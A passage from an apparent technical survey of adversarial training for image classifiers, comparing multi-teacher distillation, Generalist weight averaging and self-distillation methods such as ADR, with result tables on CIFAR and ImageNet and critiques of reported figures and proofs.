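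Deng and colleagues' headline gain of 25.75% on Tiny-ImageNet is the relative increase in W-Robust over MTARD, or seven points in absolute terms. W-Robust is an especially poor guide when accuracy is this low, because an undefended network with 55% clean accuracy and no robust accuracy would score 27.5, more than either RSLAD or MTARD.

DARHT also uses Monte Carlo dropout, averaging several passes through the student with randomly chosen units switched off. If dropout stays on during testing, the randomness can make gradients less useful to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. Deng and colleagues ran Auto-PGD and Square Attack separately instead of the full AutoAttack, so DARHT's robust accuracy may be lower than these figures.

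### An ensemble of robust teachers

Other methods use several robust teachers and no clean one. *Adversarial Training via Adaptive Knowledge Amalgamation of an Ensemble of Teachers* (Mohajer Hamidi and Ye, 2024) introduced AT-AKA, which trains three large teachers and a small student at the same time, all from random weights. Each teacher trains on its own attacked version of every image. The student receives the clean image and learns from the true label and a combination of the three teachers' logits.

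Several runs of PGD tend to find similar adversarial examples, so AT-AKA uses Stein variational gradient descent. This method changes a group of attacked images to increase their loss, with a term that pushes them apart. On one CIFAR-10 image, ten examples made this way were on average 4.6 times as far from each other as ten PGD examples. Their average loss was slightly lower, 37.8 against 41.2, but the strongest examples in the two groups were about equally strong.

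Mohajer Hamidi and Ye tried four ways to combine the teachers:

- use only the teacher with the highest loss;
- weight each teacher in proportion to its loss;
- weight each teacher by the exponential of its loss;
- choose the mixture of output probabilities closest to the student's own.

For losses of 0.5, 1.0 and 2.5, the proportional weights are 0.13, 0.25 and 0.63, and the exponential weights are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. Both rules give the most weight to the teacher that does worst on its image, the opposite of DARHT's rule. Mohajer Hamidi and Ye reason that training should concentrate on the worst case, as the inner maximum of adversarial training does. But a high loss can also mean that the teacher is wrong, and giving that teacher more weight then gives the student a worse label.

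The exponential rule usually worked best. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, the best AT-AKA student reached 31.71% AA accuracy, about three points above CGARD's student in Li, Liu and colleagues' comparison. The gain depends almost entirely on the diverse attacks. When PGD generated the teachers' images on CIFAR-10, the four versions of AT-AKA reached 48.28% to 50.51% AA accuracy, while RSLAD with three teachers and the same combination rules reached 52.17% to 52.62%. Zi and colleagues' single-teacher RSLAD student reached 51.49%, so two additional robust teachers may add about a point, though the training settings differ.

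Some of these results need independent checking. One AT-AKA student trained with PGD examples had 60.18% accuracy under twenty-step PGD, 58.43% under FGSM and 50.04% under AutoAttack. Twenty-step PGD should fool at least as many images as FGSM, which takes one large step, so PGD was probably not working properly on that network. It is also surprising that a student trained only on clean images becomes so robust, because Goldblum and colleagues found that distillation on clean images transfers robustness unreliably.

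### A student trained only on clean images

*Improving Adversarial Robustness Through Adaptive Learning-Driven Multi-Teacher Knowledge Distillation* (Ullah, Zaidi and Munir, 2025) also trains the student on clean images only. Its method, MTKD-AR, trains four copies of a small convolutional network against four different attacks, then uses them as fixed teachers, which also receive clean images. Training the student takes little compute because it requires no attack.

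The teachers' weights depend on the cosine similarity between their logits and the student's. If two teachers have similarities of 0.9 and 0.5, their weights are $1.9/3.4 = 0.56$ and $1.5/3.4 = 0.44$. Ullah and colleagues describe this as favouring reliable teachers, but the formula doesn't use the true label, so when the student is wrong, the teacher that makes the same mistake gets more weight.

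On MNIST, with a perturbation limit of 0.1, the student reached 97.66% clean accuracy and 92.98% under PGD. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale clothing pictures, it reached 91.19% clean accuracy and about 90% under PGD. The test used the same four attacks the teachers had trained against: FGSM, two variants of FGSM with a random start, and PGD. It did not include AutoAttack. A 2026 workshop version, *Trustworthy Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Learning-Driven Multi-Teacher Knowledge Distillation* (Ullah, Zaidi and Munir), adds CIFAR-10 but keeps the same attacks.

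Some figures from these tests are also hard to believe. A student of the PGD-trained teacher scored 90.94% on MNIST under PGD but only 40.91% under FGSM, a much weaker attack. On Fashion-MNIST, the FGSM-trained teacher scored 92.09% on clean images and 97.34% under attack, although an attack should not make a classifier more accurate. Ullah and colleagues mention testing attacks on a cloned network, so the adversarial examples may have come from a different network than the one being tested. Until someone runs AutoAttack directly on the student, there is little reason to believe it is robust.

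Researchers have also taken the idea beyond image classifiers. *MMT-ARD* (2025) applies multi-teacher adversarial distillation to vision-language models, which process images and text together.

### What the clean teacher adds to the robust one

B-MTARD differs from RSLAD in several ways besides the number of teachers, including the attack and the weights. Takahashi and colleagues better isolated the clean teacher's effect by adding a clean teacher to Information Bottleneck Distillation (IBD), an existing single-teacher method, and changing little else.

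The information bottleneck principle holds that a network's internal features $Z$ should keep what they reveal about the label $Y$ and discard the rest of the input $X$:

$$\max \; I(Z;Y) - \beta\, I(X;Z)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. Mutual information is hard to compute in a deep network. IBD replaces the first term with a loss on a robust teacher's soft labels and the second with a penalty on differences between the teacher's and the student's features. Learned attention weights $A_{ij}$ decide how strongly the teacher's layer $i$ guides the student's layer $j$.

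Takahashi and colleagues tested two extensions. Double distillation (DD) takes the labels for clean images from a clean teacher and leaves the rest of IBD as it was:

$$L_{\text{DD}} = 0.1\,\mathrm{CE}\big(S(x), T_{\text{nat}}(x)\big) + 0.9\,\mathrm{CE}\big(S(x'), T_{\text{adv}}(x')\big) + 0.8\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\big\|t_i(x') - s_j(x')\big\|^2$$

Here $t_i$ and $s_j$ are the robust teacher's and the student's features, converted to a common size. Joint distillation (JD) also matches the clean teacher's features on clean images, with a separate set of attention weights. On CIFAR-10, both teachers are WRN-34-10s.

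Each cell in the table gives clean accuracy, then AA accuracy. In the first row, weight decay, a penalty on large weights, applies to all parameters. In the second, some parameters are exempt and the training attack takes twenty steps. The rows that give a number of weights vary the student's size and use each method's better setup. The CIFAR-100 row also uses the better setup for each method.

| Image set and student | IBD, robust teacher only | DD | JD |
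|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, full weight decay | 83.25 / 51.81 | 84.08 / 51.69 | 84.02 / 51.89 |
| CIFAR-10, partial weight decay | 83.62 / 51.78 | 84.37 / 51.40 | 84.38 / 51.39 |
| CIFAR-10, 1 million weights | 78.87 / 44.29 | 78.84 / 44.39 | 79.56 / 43.55 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 million weights | 81.91 / 48.82 | 82.52 / 48.51 | 82.07 / 48.11 |
| CIFAR-10, 21 million weights | 83.93 / 53.52 | 84.97 / 53.48 | 85.08 / 53.36 |
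| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 variant | 58.28 / 29.04 | 59.09 / 28.26 | 59.45 / 28.79 |

For the ResNet-18 variant on CIFAR-10, the clean teacher adds about 0.8 points of clean accuracy and changes AA accuracy by between −0.4 and +0.1. The largest student gains about a point of clean accuracy and loses almost no robustness. For the smallest student, DD doesn't help, and JD raises clean accuracy by 0.7 points but lowers AA accuracy by as much. A larger student probably has more capacity to fit two sets of targets. Takahashi and colleagues report one figure for each setting without the variation between runs, so the smallest differences may be due to chance.

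Tuning IBD recovers much of this gain. When Takahashi and colleagues raised the weight on clean images from 0.10 to 0.15, IBD reached 83.65% clean and 52.07% AA accuracy. The harmonic mean of these, the measure they prefer, is 64.19, compared with 64.16 for the best dual-teacher result. By that measure, the robust teacher alone is just as good on CIFAR-10, and training takes about two-thirds as long as with two teachers.

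B-MTARD gains six points of clean accuracy, while DD and JD gain about one. Most of the difference appears to come from B-MTARD's balancing. Adding its adjustable weights and temperatures to JD raised clean accuracy from 84.02% to 86.77% and lowered AA accuracy from 51.89% to 47.14%. FGSM accuracy stayed at 60.86%, so a test with FGSM alone would have missed the loss of robustness. JD gives attacked images a fixed weight of 0.9. MTARD's rule would give them the same weight only if the fraction of the attacked loss that remained were nine times the fraction of the clean loss that remained, so in practice the rule shifts training towards clean images.

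Other methods reach a similar balance without a robust teacher. On CIFAR-100, the ResNet-18 averages for LBGAT and the single-network AR-AT in Waseda and colleagues' runs match or exceed B-MTARD's clean and AA accuracy. On CIFAR-10, AR-AT has 1.7 points less clean accuracy than B-MTARD but 3.9 points more AA accuracy.

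## Generalist: separately trained networks averaged into one

MTARD and similar methods train one student to match the outputs of a clean teacher and a robust teacher. *Generalist* (Wang and Wang, 2023) combines weights instead of outputs. It trains one network on clean images and another on attacked images, and keeps a running average of their weights, which becomes the finished classifier. Late in training, it copies this average back into both networks every few epochs. *Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to several kinds of attack.

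Generalist trains two networks and keeps three sets of weights in memory, one for each network and one for their average, but only the average is used after training. The network trained on clean data needs no attack, so it adds little computation to PGD-AT. Wang and Wang trained Generalist with ResNet-18 in 397 minutes on one graphics card, compared with 414 minutes for TRADES.

### The algorithm

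Write $\theta_n$ for the weights of the clean network, $\theta_r$ for those of the robust network and $\theta_g$ for the average. At every step, the clean network takes an ordinary update on a batch of images, and the robust network takes a PGD-AT update on attacked versions of the same batch. Both use the true labels and the cross-entropy loss. The average then moves slightly towards a mixture of the two:

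$$\theta_g \leftarrow 0.999\,\theta_g + 0.001\,\big(\gamma\,\theta_r + (1-\gamma)\,\theta_n\big)$$

The mixing ratio $\gamma$ is the robust network's share of the average. It stays at 1 until epoch 80, then falls linearly to 0 at epoch 120, the end of training. From epoch 75 on, $\theta_n$ and $\theta_r$ are both set to $\theta_g$ at the end of every fifth epoch, and the two networks continue training from there.

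Suppose that at epoch 90, when $\gamma$ is 0.75, one weight is 0.40 in the robust network, 0.60 in the clean network and 0.44 in the average. The mixture is $0.75 \times 0.40 + 0.25 \times 0.60 = 0.45$, so the average moves from 0.44 to 0.44001. If the two networks' weights did not change, a thousand such updates would bring the average to 0.446. The average is also copied into both networks at epoch 90, so the weight becomes 0.44 in each.

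Under this schedule, the clean network's first 75 epochs don't affect the result. The clean network contributes nothing to the average until epoch 80, because $\gamma$ is 1 until then, and the first copy, at epoch 75, replaces its weights with averaged weights from the robust network. In effect, Generalist trains a robust network for most of the run, branches off a copy that trains on clean images for five epochs at a time, and merges the two. ARREST does roughly the reverse, since it starts from a clean network and fine-tunes it on attacked images.

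Wang and Wang chose this schedule by experiment. One alternative, which brought the clean network in from epoch 40 and ended with $\gamma$ at 0.2, gave lower clean and robust accuracy.

### Why the networks must stay close

Averaging requires every weight in one network to have a counterpart in the other, so the networks need the same architecture. Distillation works across architectures, so a robust WideResNet can teach a MobileNet-V2.

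Averaging the weights of two networks with the same architecture can fail, because the networks can compute the same function with their neurons in a different order. For example, networks A and B each have inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ and two hidden neurons, which pass on positive inputs and turn negative ones into zero. In network A, the first neuron receives $x_1$, the second receives $x_2$, and the output is the first neuron's value minus the second's. Network B has the same neurons in the opposite order, so its output is the second neuron's value minus the first's. The two networks agree on every input, but averaging their weights makes both output weights zero, so the merged network always outputs zero.

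Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022), in *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training*, found that averaging fails just as completely in large networks. They trained two vision transformers on ImageNet, a set of photographs in a thousand classes, one on clean images and one on images attacked with a limit of 4/255. The clean network had 82.64% clean accuracy, and the robust one had 76.88% clean and 56.19% robust accuracy under PGD. An equal average of their weights had 0.14% clean and 0.01% robust accuracy, close to random guessing. Even an average weighted one-tenth to the clean network and nine-tenths to the robust one had only 28.72% clean and 8.56% robust accuracy.

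Part of the problem is that the neurons of separately trained networks are in different orders. *Optimizing Mode Connectivity via Neuron Alignment* (2020) looked for paths in weight space between robust networks trained separately on CIFAR-100. Robust accuracy dropped along these paths, but much less when the two networks' neurons were first put in matching order.

Generalist avoids the problem by giving both networks the same starting point every five epochs. Rebuffi and colleagues avoided it by sharing almost all the weights. Of the 86 million weights in their transformer, only 768 had separate versions for clean and attacked images. Mixing the two versions in different proportions moved the network smoothly between high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy. This transformer needed some separate weights, but not a whole second network. When all weights were shared, a network trained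 on both kinds of image kept no robustness.

### What the theorems say

Wang and Wang's main theorem bounds the expected loss of the averaged network. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\ell(\theta_g) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\,\ell(\theta) + \frac{R_T}{T} + 2\sqrt{\frac{2}{T}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}$$

Here $\theta$ is any fixed set of weights, $T$ is the number of updates, and losses lie between 0 and 1. The regret $R_T$ is the extra loss the two networks accumulated during training compared with the best fixed weights for each task, averaged over the two tasks. For 47,000 updates and $\delta = 0.05$, the last term is about 0.02. If both networks learn their own tasks well, $R_T/T$ is small, and the averaged network should do nearly as well as any single set of weights.

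The proof assumes that the loss is convex in the weights, so that the loss of an average is never higher than the average of the losses. Deep networks don't have this property. Two networks could both be perfect classifiers, and their average could still be useless. The proof also assumes that the regret of the averaged weights is no larger than $R_T$. Even with convex losses, a similar bound would hold for one network trained on both tasks, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer two.

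The extended paper adds a theorem about stability. A training method is $\epsilon$-stable if replacing one training example changes the loss on any test example by at most $\epsilon$. If network $a$ has stability $\epsilon_a$ and mixing weight $\gamma_a$, the theorem states that the merged network's stability satisfies

$$\epsilon_g \;\le\; \sum_a \gamma_a\,\epsilon_a + C\sum_a \gamma_a\,\|\theta_a - \bar\theta\|^2$$

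where $\bar\theta$ is the previous average and $C$ is a constant. The second sum grows as the networks drift away from the average, which fits the evidence that merging fails for distant networks.

This proof has a gap because one of its lemmas is false for cross-entropy. The lemma states that when several networks' outputs change, the loss of their averaged output changes by no more than the average of the individual changes in loss. Suppose there are two classes and two networks with equal weight. The first network's logit for the true class leads the other logit by 10, and replacing a training example cuts the lead to 5. In the second network, the true class's logit trails by 10 both before and after the replacement. The first network's loss rises by less than 0.01 and the second's doesn't change, but the loss of the averaged output rises from 0.69 to 2.58. The argument would work if stability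 were defined by changes in the outputs instead of the loss.

### Results on CIFAR and ImageNet

The table gives Wang and Wang's results on CIFAR-10, with clean accuracy first and AA accuracy second. The half-and-half loss averages the clean and attacked losses of one network, so it is the closest single-network counterpart to Generalist.

| Method | ResNet-18 | WRN-32-10 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 84.32 / 44.37 | 87.32 / 46.11 |
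| Half-and-half loss | 87.84 / 40.06 | 89.27 / 44.81 |
| TRADES, $\beta=1$ | 87.88 / 40.32 | 87.20 / 49.81 |
| TRADES, $\beta=6$ | 83.91 / 48.20 | 85.11 / 52.19 |
| Generalist | 89.09 / 46.07 | 91.03 / 52.91 |

Generalist has the highest clean accuracy in both columns. The extended paper keeps only the TRADES network with $\beta=1$, a setting that favours clean accuracy, so Generalist appears almost six points more robust than TRADES on ResNet-18. Compared with TRADES at $\beta=6$, Generalist is 2.1 points less robust but has 5.2 points more clean accuracy. This is still a much better trade-off than lowering $\beta$ from 6 to 1 in TRADES, which raises clean accuracy by 4.0 points but lowers AA accuracy by 7.9 points.

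The apparent gain over PGD-AT in both measures depends on a weak baseline. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) got 82.92% clean and 46.74% AA accuracy from PGD-AT on ResNet-18, making it slightly more robust than Generalist. They also list PGD-AT with weight averaging, on a close variant of the same network, at 83.50% and 49.89%. This is the fairer baseline because Generalist includes such averaging by design. Generalist's clean accuracy is 5.6 points higher than this baseline's, and its AA accuracy is 3.8 points lower.

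Generalist compares better on the larger network. Its robustness is about the same as LBGAT's on the similar WRN-34-10, and its clean accuracy is almost three points higher. But it is only about as good as AR-AT, the single-network method from Waseda and colleagues. With weight averaging, AR-AT has about one point less clean accuracy and one point more AA accuracy than Generalist.

On CIFAR-100, Generalist's ResNet-18 reached 62.97% clean and 23.96% AA accuracy, against 60.10% and 23.87% for PGD-AT. On the same architecture, AR-AT's clean accuracy is 4.5 points higher than Generalist's, and its AA accuracy is 0.6 points lower. AR-AT also has higher clean accuracy than the undefended ResNet-18 in Wang and Wang's experiments, which reached 65.74%, so their training settings probably lowered the accuracy of every method they compared.

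The gains on ImageNet are smaller. At a limit of 4/255, a ResNet-50 trained with PGD-AT reached 64.02% clean accuracy and 34.96% AA accuracy, while one trained with Generalist reached 65.48% and 35.88%. On a wider network, WRN-50-2, Generalist raised clean accuracy from 68.46% to 68.92% and AA accuracy from 38.14% to 39.60%. The test used 5,000 images, so each figure has a sampling error of about 0.7 points. Wang and colleagues doubled the number of training epochs on ImageNet, and it is unclear whether the PGD-AT networks also got the extra training.

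### What the settings change

Wang and Wang varied the interval between copies from 1 to 15 epochs in the two-network version. Clean accuracy was highest at intermediate intervals, where robust accuracy was roughly at its lowest. Changing the interval therefore seems to trade one accuracy for the other more than it improves both.

The learning rates have a similar effect. With both networks at 0.1, the ResNet-18 reached 90.12% clean and 41.86% AA accuracy. With both at 0.01, it reached 88.40% and 48.03%. This is arguably better than the result with the published setting, which uses 0.1 for the clean network and 0.01 for the robust one.

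Wang and Wang also applied weight averaging within each network, in addition to the average that merges the two. When both networks had it, clean and robust accuracy improved. When only the clean network had it, clean accuracy rose and robust accuracy fell. They suggest that the averaged network learns its task faster, so the two networks no longer progress at the same rate.

The choice of checkpoint also affects the balance between clean and robust accuracy, because the clean network's share of the mixture rises from zero to 100% over the last 40 epochs. Wang and Wang chose their checkpoint using the test set, as Rice and colleagues did.

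Neither paper tests the most informative alternative, a single network with weight averaging that trains on attacked images until epoch 80 and then on a growing share of clean ones. The gain could therefore come from the schedule and the averaging as much as from the second network.

### Robustness to several kinds of attack

The usual limit caps the change to each number in an image at 8/255. Another common limit, written $\|\delta\|_2 \le 128/255$, caps the square root of the sum of the squared changes at about 0.5. Each limit allows changes that the other forbids. Changing all 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 stays within the first limit, but the square root is then 1.74, more than three times the second limit. An attacker under the second limit can change a single number by 128/255, which is sixteen times what the first allows. A network trained against one kind of attack can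 therefore remain vulnerable to the other.

Wang and colleagues train a separate network for each kind of attack. One version averages two robust networks, one for each limit, and another adds a clean network. In the three-network version, the network for the usual limit has all the weight until epoch 80. Its weight then falls, and the other two split the rest equally. At epoch 100, the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25.

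The table gives results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. MSD is a single-network method whose attack chooses between the two limits at every step. RMC, from *Bridging Models to Defend* (2023), uses a low-loss curve in weight space between two trained networks.

| Method | Clean (%) | AA, usual limit (%) | AA, second limit (%) | Average of the two (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 84.32 | 44.37 | 56.99 | 50.68 |
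| MSD | 82.91 | 46.08 | 58.97 | 52.53 |
| RMC | 82.00 | 48.32 | 55.57 | 51.95 |
| Generalist, clean and usual limit | 89.09 | 46.07 | 58.11 | 52.09 |
| Generalist, both limits | 86.94 | 46.24 | 65.09 | 55.67 |
| Generalist, three networks | 88.03 | 43.23 | 63.40 | 53.32 |

Wang and colleagues call the average in the last column "union" robustness, but a union normally counts only the images that withstand both attacks. That share can't exceed the lower of the two accuracies. For the version with both limits it is at most 46.24%, about the same as the upper bound for MSD, although their averages differ by three points. For the three-network version it is at most 43.23%, below the upper bound for PGD-AT. *Bridging Models to Defend* scores a network by its accuracy under the worst type of attack, and RMC comes first by that measure on ResNet-18. On WRN-32-10, the version with both limits leads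 by both the average and this measure, with 53.29% against the usual limit and 68.07% against the second.

One CIFAR-100 average is also wrong. Wang and colleagues report 33.84% for a ResNet-18 with accuracies of 24.23% and 38.25%, which average 31.24%. With the correct average, the network's lead over MSD falls from 4.9 points to 2.3.

The three-network version is a compromise between the two-network versions. Compared with the two-network version with both limits, its clean accuracy is 1.1 points higher, but its AA accuracy is 3.0 points lower at the usual limit and 1.7 points lower at the second. On images with blur, noise and other natural distortions, which no version trained on, it beat the clean-and-robust pair in all eight comparisons, but by at most 0.6 points.

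Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues (2023), in *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts*, merged networks trained for different attack limits. They trained one robust WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10, fine-tuned copies of it for ten epochs against other kinds of attack, and averaged the networks once, without copying the average back into them. The best average withstood all three kinds of attack on 42.0% of the images. A single network trained jointly, on whichever of the three attacks raised its loss most, did so on 47.2%. The advantage of joint training over merging was clearest for the two most dissimilar kinds of attack.

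Merging lets a user change the balance between kinds of robustness after training, by averaging the same networks in different proportions. Occasionally the merged network also outperforms the networks it combines. An average weighted 90% to the original network and 10% to a copy fine-tuned for the second limit was more robust at the usual limit than the original, which had trained for that limit alone.

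## Networks that teach themselves

Generalist averages its networks' weights over training and copies the average back into those networks. Such an average can also serve as a teacher. In self-distillation, a network learns from an earlier or averaged copy of itself, so nobody has to train or download a separate teacher.

Weight averaging makes it harder to separate single-network methods from two-network ones. If the averaged weights only replace the trained weights at the end, training runs exactly as it would without averaging, and the method still uses a single network. Once the averaged copy's outputs become training targets, a second set of weights influences training, although gradient descent never updates them. Such a method trains one network, holds two in memory during training and runs one afterwards.

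Most work on self-distillation against robust overfitting dates from 2021 to 2024. SAAD and Generalist++, both from 2025, use weight averaging as part of a larger method.

### Weight averaging on its own

After every training step, an exponential moving average (EMA) moves the averaged weights $\bar\theta$ slightly towards the current weights $\theta$:

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow \tau\,\bar\theta + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

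With $\tau = 0.999$, the last 693 steps supply half of the average, a little under two epochs on CIFAR-10 with the usual batches of 128 images. Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) instead gives equal weight to all the snapshots it collects.

Averaging reduces robust overfitting but doesn't prevent it. In experiments on data augmentation, Rebuffi and colleagues found that an EMA network's robust accuracy still declined after the cut in the learning rate, because the older, better weights gradually counted for less in the average. They suspected that averaging would help more if the network's robust accuracy held steady between steps. To test this, they used MixUp, which blends pairs of training images and slows robust overfitting. Without averaging, MixUp's best robust accuracy was lower than that of random crops, but with averaging it was higher. CutMix, which pastes part of one image into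 another, worked better still. With averaging, it beat random crops by 3.06 points on a WRN-28-10, and their best network reached 60.07% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without extra data. The snapshots in the average had similar accuracy but made different mistakes, so averaging them worked somewhat like an ensemble.

Wu, Wang and Chen (2023), in *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, measured the effect of averaging alone on two networks and three image sets. Averaging raised the AA accuracy of PGD-AT by 1.1 to 2.0 points in all six comparisons. Its effect on clean accuracy ranged from a loss of 2.3 points to a gain of 4.1.

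### Why attacked images may need softer labels

PGD-AT gives an attacked image the same label as the original. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, argued that this amounts to training on wrong labels. Suppose an attack makes a group of cat pictures ambiguous, so that "cat" is the correct label for only 90% of them. Labelling them all "cat" is then like mislabelling one in ten, and a network that trains long enough will memorise the errors.

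To test this, Dong and colleagues attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, kept the altered images fixed and trained an ordinary classifier on them. The classifier clearly overfitted at an attack limit of 16/255. Training on images with random Gaussian noise caused no overfitting, even at 80/255, so large changes to the images are not enough to cause it. However, 16/255 is twice the usual limit, and fewer images become ambiguous at 8/255.

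They also proved a lower bound on the share of wrong labels. The bound's only positive term is proportional to how uncertain the clean images' labels are. If every clean image has one certain label, the bound falls below zero and gives no information. CIFAR-10 is close to that case, so the experiments support the argument better than the theorem does.

One remedy for label noise is to label attacked images with the output of a trained robust network, after automatically choosing the temperature and how much of the true label to mix in. Label noise may not fully explain why soft labels help. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) notes that no unified account yet explains why they both raise peak robustness and reduce robust overfitting.

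### Self-distillation with SWA

*Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) combines distillation with SWA. The student learns from two networks of its own architecture, one trained on clean images and one with PGD-AT, while SWA averages the student's weights. This is self-distillation only in the sense that the teachers and student share an architecture. It takes three training runs, so it saves no training compute over using an ordinary teacher of the same size.

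The method nearly eliminates robust overfitting. *Soften to Defend* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that a ResNet-18 trained this way on CIFAR-10 had 84.7% clean and 49.3% AA accuracy at the best checkpoint, and 85.4% and 49.4% at the last. With PGD-AT, AA accuracy fell from 47.7% at the best checkpoint to 40.2% at the last. The method's best checkpoint was 1.6 points higher in AA accuracy than PGD-AT's and 4.0 points higher in clean accuracy. The clean teacher may account for much of the gain in clean accuracy, as it does in MTARD. Yu and colleagues did not test distillation and SWA separately, so their results don't show how much each contributed.

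### Consistency with an averaged copy

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Alleviating Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training With Consistency Regularization*, did without finished teachers. They used the Mean Teacher technique from semi-supervised learning, in which an EMA copy supplies the targets. With $f$ for the student's output probabilities and $\bar f$ for the copy's, the loss is

$$L = \mathrm{CE}\big(f(x'),y\big) + \lambda\,\big\|f(x') - \bar f(x)\big\|^2$$

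The second term resembles the matching term in TRADES, except that the clean output comes from the averaged copy, so the loss can't pull it directly towards the attacked output. Training starts as PGD-AT. The second term is added at epoch 100 of 200, when the learning rate first drops, and its weight rises gradually to 30. From epoch 100, the attack also tries to increase this term. The averaged copy is the final classifier.

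On CIFAR-10, the method raised a ResNet-18's AA accuracy from 46.96% to 50.75% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged, at 83.56%. On CIFAR-100, it raised clean accuracy from 56.96% to 58.17% and AA accuracy from 24.13% to 26.03%. When the matching term was active from the first epoch instead of starting late, the CIFAR-10 network reached only 79.46% clean and 49.63% AA accuracy, probably because an untrained copy gives poor targets.

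Zhang, Gao and colleagues measured overfitting as the gap between robust accuracy on the training and test sets at the last checkpoint. Under PGD, this gap shrank from 42.05 to 17.41 points. They don't report the fall from best to last checkpoint. The two measures aren't comparable, because a method can shrink the gap by fitting the training images less closely.

Using the matching term without the averaging gave almost the same gap between training and test accuracy as using both, and by the end of training, almost the same robust accuracy under PGD. So in this method, matching the outputs prevents most of the overfitting, and the averaged copy adds little.

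### How ADR builds a label

Wu, Wang and Chen put the averaged copy's output into the label itself. Their method, Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification (ADR), starts from the copy's logits $\bar z(x)$ on the clean image:

$$P = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\bar z(x)/\tau\big)$$

$$\lambda_i = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\Big(\lambda - \big(\max_k P_k - P_y\big)\Big), \qquad q = \lambda_i P + (1-\lambda_i)\,\mathbf{y}$$

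Here $\tau$ is a softmax temperature, $\mathbf{y}$ puts all probability on the true class, and clip keeps $\lambda_i$ between 0 and 1. The label $q$ replaces the true label in both the attack and the training loss. On CIFAR-10, $\lambda$ rises from 0.7 to 0.95 over training, and $\tau$ falls from 2.5 to 2. Both follow a cosine curve, so they change fastest in the middle of training.

Halfway through training, $\lambda$ is 0.825 and $\tau$ is 2.25. With three classes and a picture of a cat, suppose the copy produces logits of 4.5 for cat, 2.25 for dog and 0 for truck. Dividing by the temperature gives 2, 1 and 0, and the softmax of these gives cat a probability of 0.665. The copy is right, so $\lambda_i$ stays at 0.825, and the probability of cat in the label is $0.825 \times 0.665 + 0.175 = 0.724$. If the cat and dog logits were swapped, the probability of dog would exceed that of cat by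 0.421, and $\lambda_i$ would fall to $0.825 - 0.421 = 0.404$.

| | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy's softened output, when right | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| ADR label | 0.724 | 0.202 | 0.074 |
| Copy's softened output, when wrong | 0.245 | 0.665 | 0.090 |
| ADR label | 0.695 | 0.269 | 0.036 |

Without the adjustment, the second label would give "dog" 0.549 and "cat" only 0.377. The adjustment always keeps the true class the most probable. If $d$ is the gap, the true class has the highest probability whenever $\lambda_i(1+d)$ is below 1. With the adjustment, this product is $(\lambda-d)(1+d) = \lambda - d(1-\lambda) - d^2$, which is never more than $\lambda$. DGAD guards against the same error by swapping the two probabilities.

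The schedule has little direct effect on the label. For the same correct logits, the label gives "cat" 0.745 at the start of training and 0.714 at the end, because the falling temperature offsets most of the rise in $\lambda$. Changes in the copy affect the label far more. At the start, the copy's output over ten classes is nearly uniform, so the label gives the true class about $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.37$ and every other class 0.07. This is plain label smoothing, which takes some probability from the true class and spreads it evenly. As the copy learns, the label begins to give "dog" and "truck" different probabilities. The temperature also lowers the confidence that the copy passes on to the label. In the example, the copy's unsoftened output would give "cat" 0.90.

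The table gives Wu, Wang and Chen's results for ResNet-18, tested with the trained weights instead of the averaged ones. Clean accuracy is for the best checkpoint.

| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 AA, best → last | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 AA, best → last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 82.52 | 48.81 → 43.19 | 55.81 | 24.95 → 19.66 |
| PGD-AT with ADR | 82.41 | 50.38 → 47.18 | 56.10 | 26.87 → 24.23 |
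| TRADES | 82.95 | 50.10 → 48.17 | 56.37 | 24.71 → 23.78 |
| TRADES with ADR | 83.40 | 51.02 → 50.40 | 56.54 | 26.42 → 25.15 |

ADR raises AA accuracy at the best checkpoint by 0.9 to 1.9 points and slightly changes clean accuracy. With PGD-AT, AA accuracy still falls by about three points after its peak. A likely reason is that the averaged copy gives too much weight to recent steps. Its decay rate is 0.995, so half of the average comes from the last 138 steps, about a third of an epoch. The copy therefore overfits almost as soon as the network does, and Lee and Chung found that an overfitted checkpoint makes a bad teacher.

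### What the labels add to the averaging

ADR already keeps an averaged copy of its weights, so testing that copy instead of the trained weights gives weight averaging with no extra computation. Wu, Wang and Chen tested averaging and ADR labels separately and together. They also tested averaging with adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which uses ordinary hard labels. Each cell shows clean accuracy, then AA accuracy, at the best checkpoint.

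| Training | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, WRN-34-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 82.52 / 48.81 | 85.15 / 52.12 | 55.81 / 24.95 | 61.12 / 28.45 |
| Averaging | 83.71 / 49.93 | 83.48 / 53.97 | 53.54 / 26.27 | 60.04 / 30.22 |
| ADR labels | 82.41 / 50.38 | 84.67 / 53.25 | 56.10 / 26.87 | 59.76 / 29.35 |
| Averaging and ADR labels | 82.89 / 50.85 | 82.93 / 54.10 | 58.30 / 27.51 | 57.42 / 30.46 |
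| Averaging and AWP | 82.91 / 50.72 | 87.42 / 55.01 | 59.06 / 27.36 | 63.11 / 30.73 |

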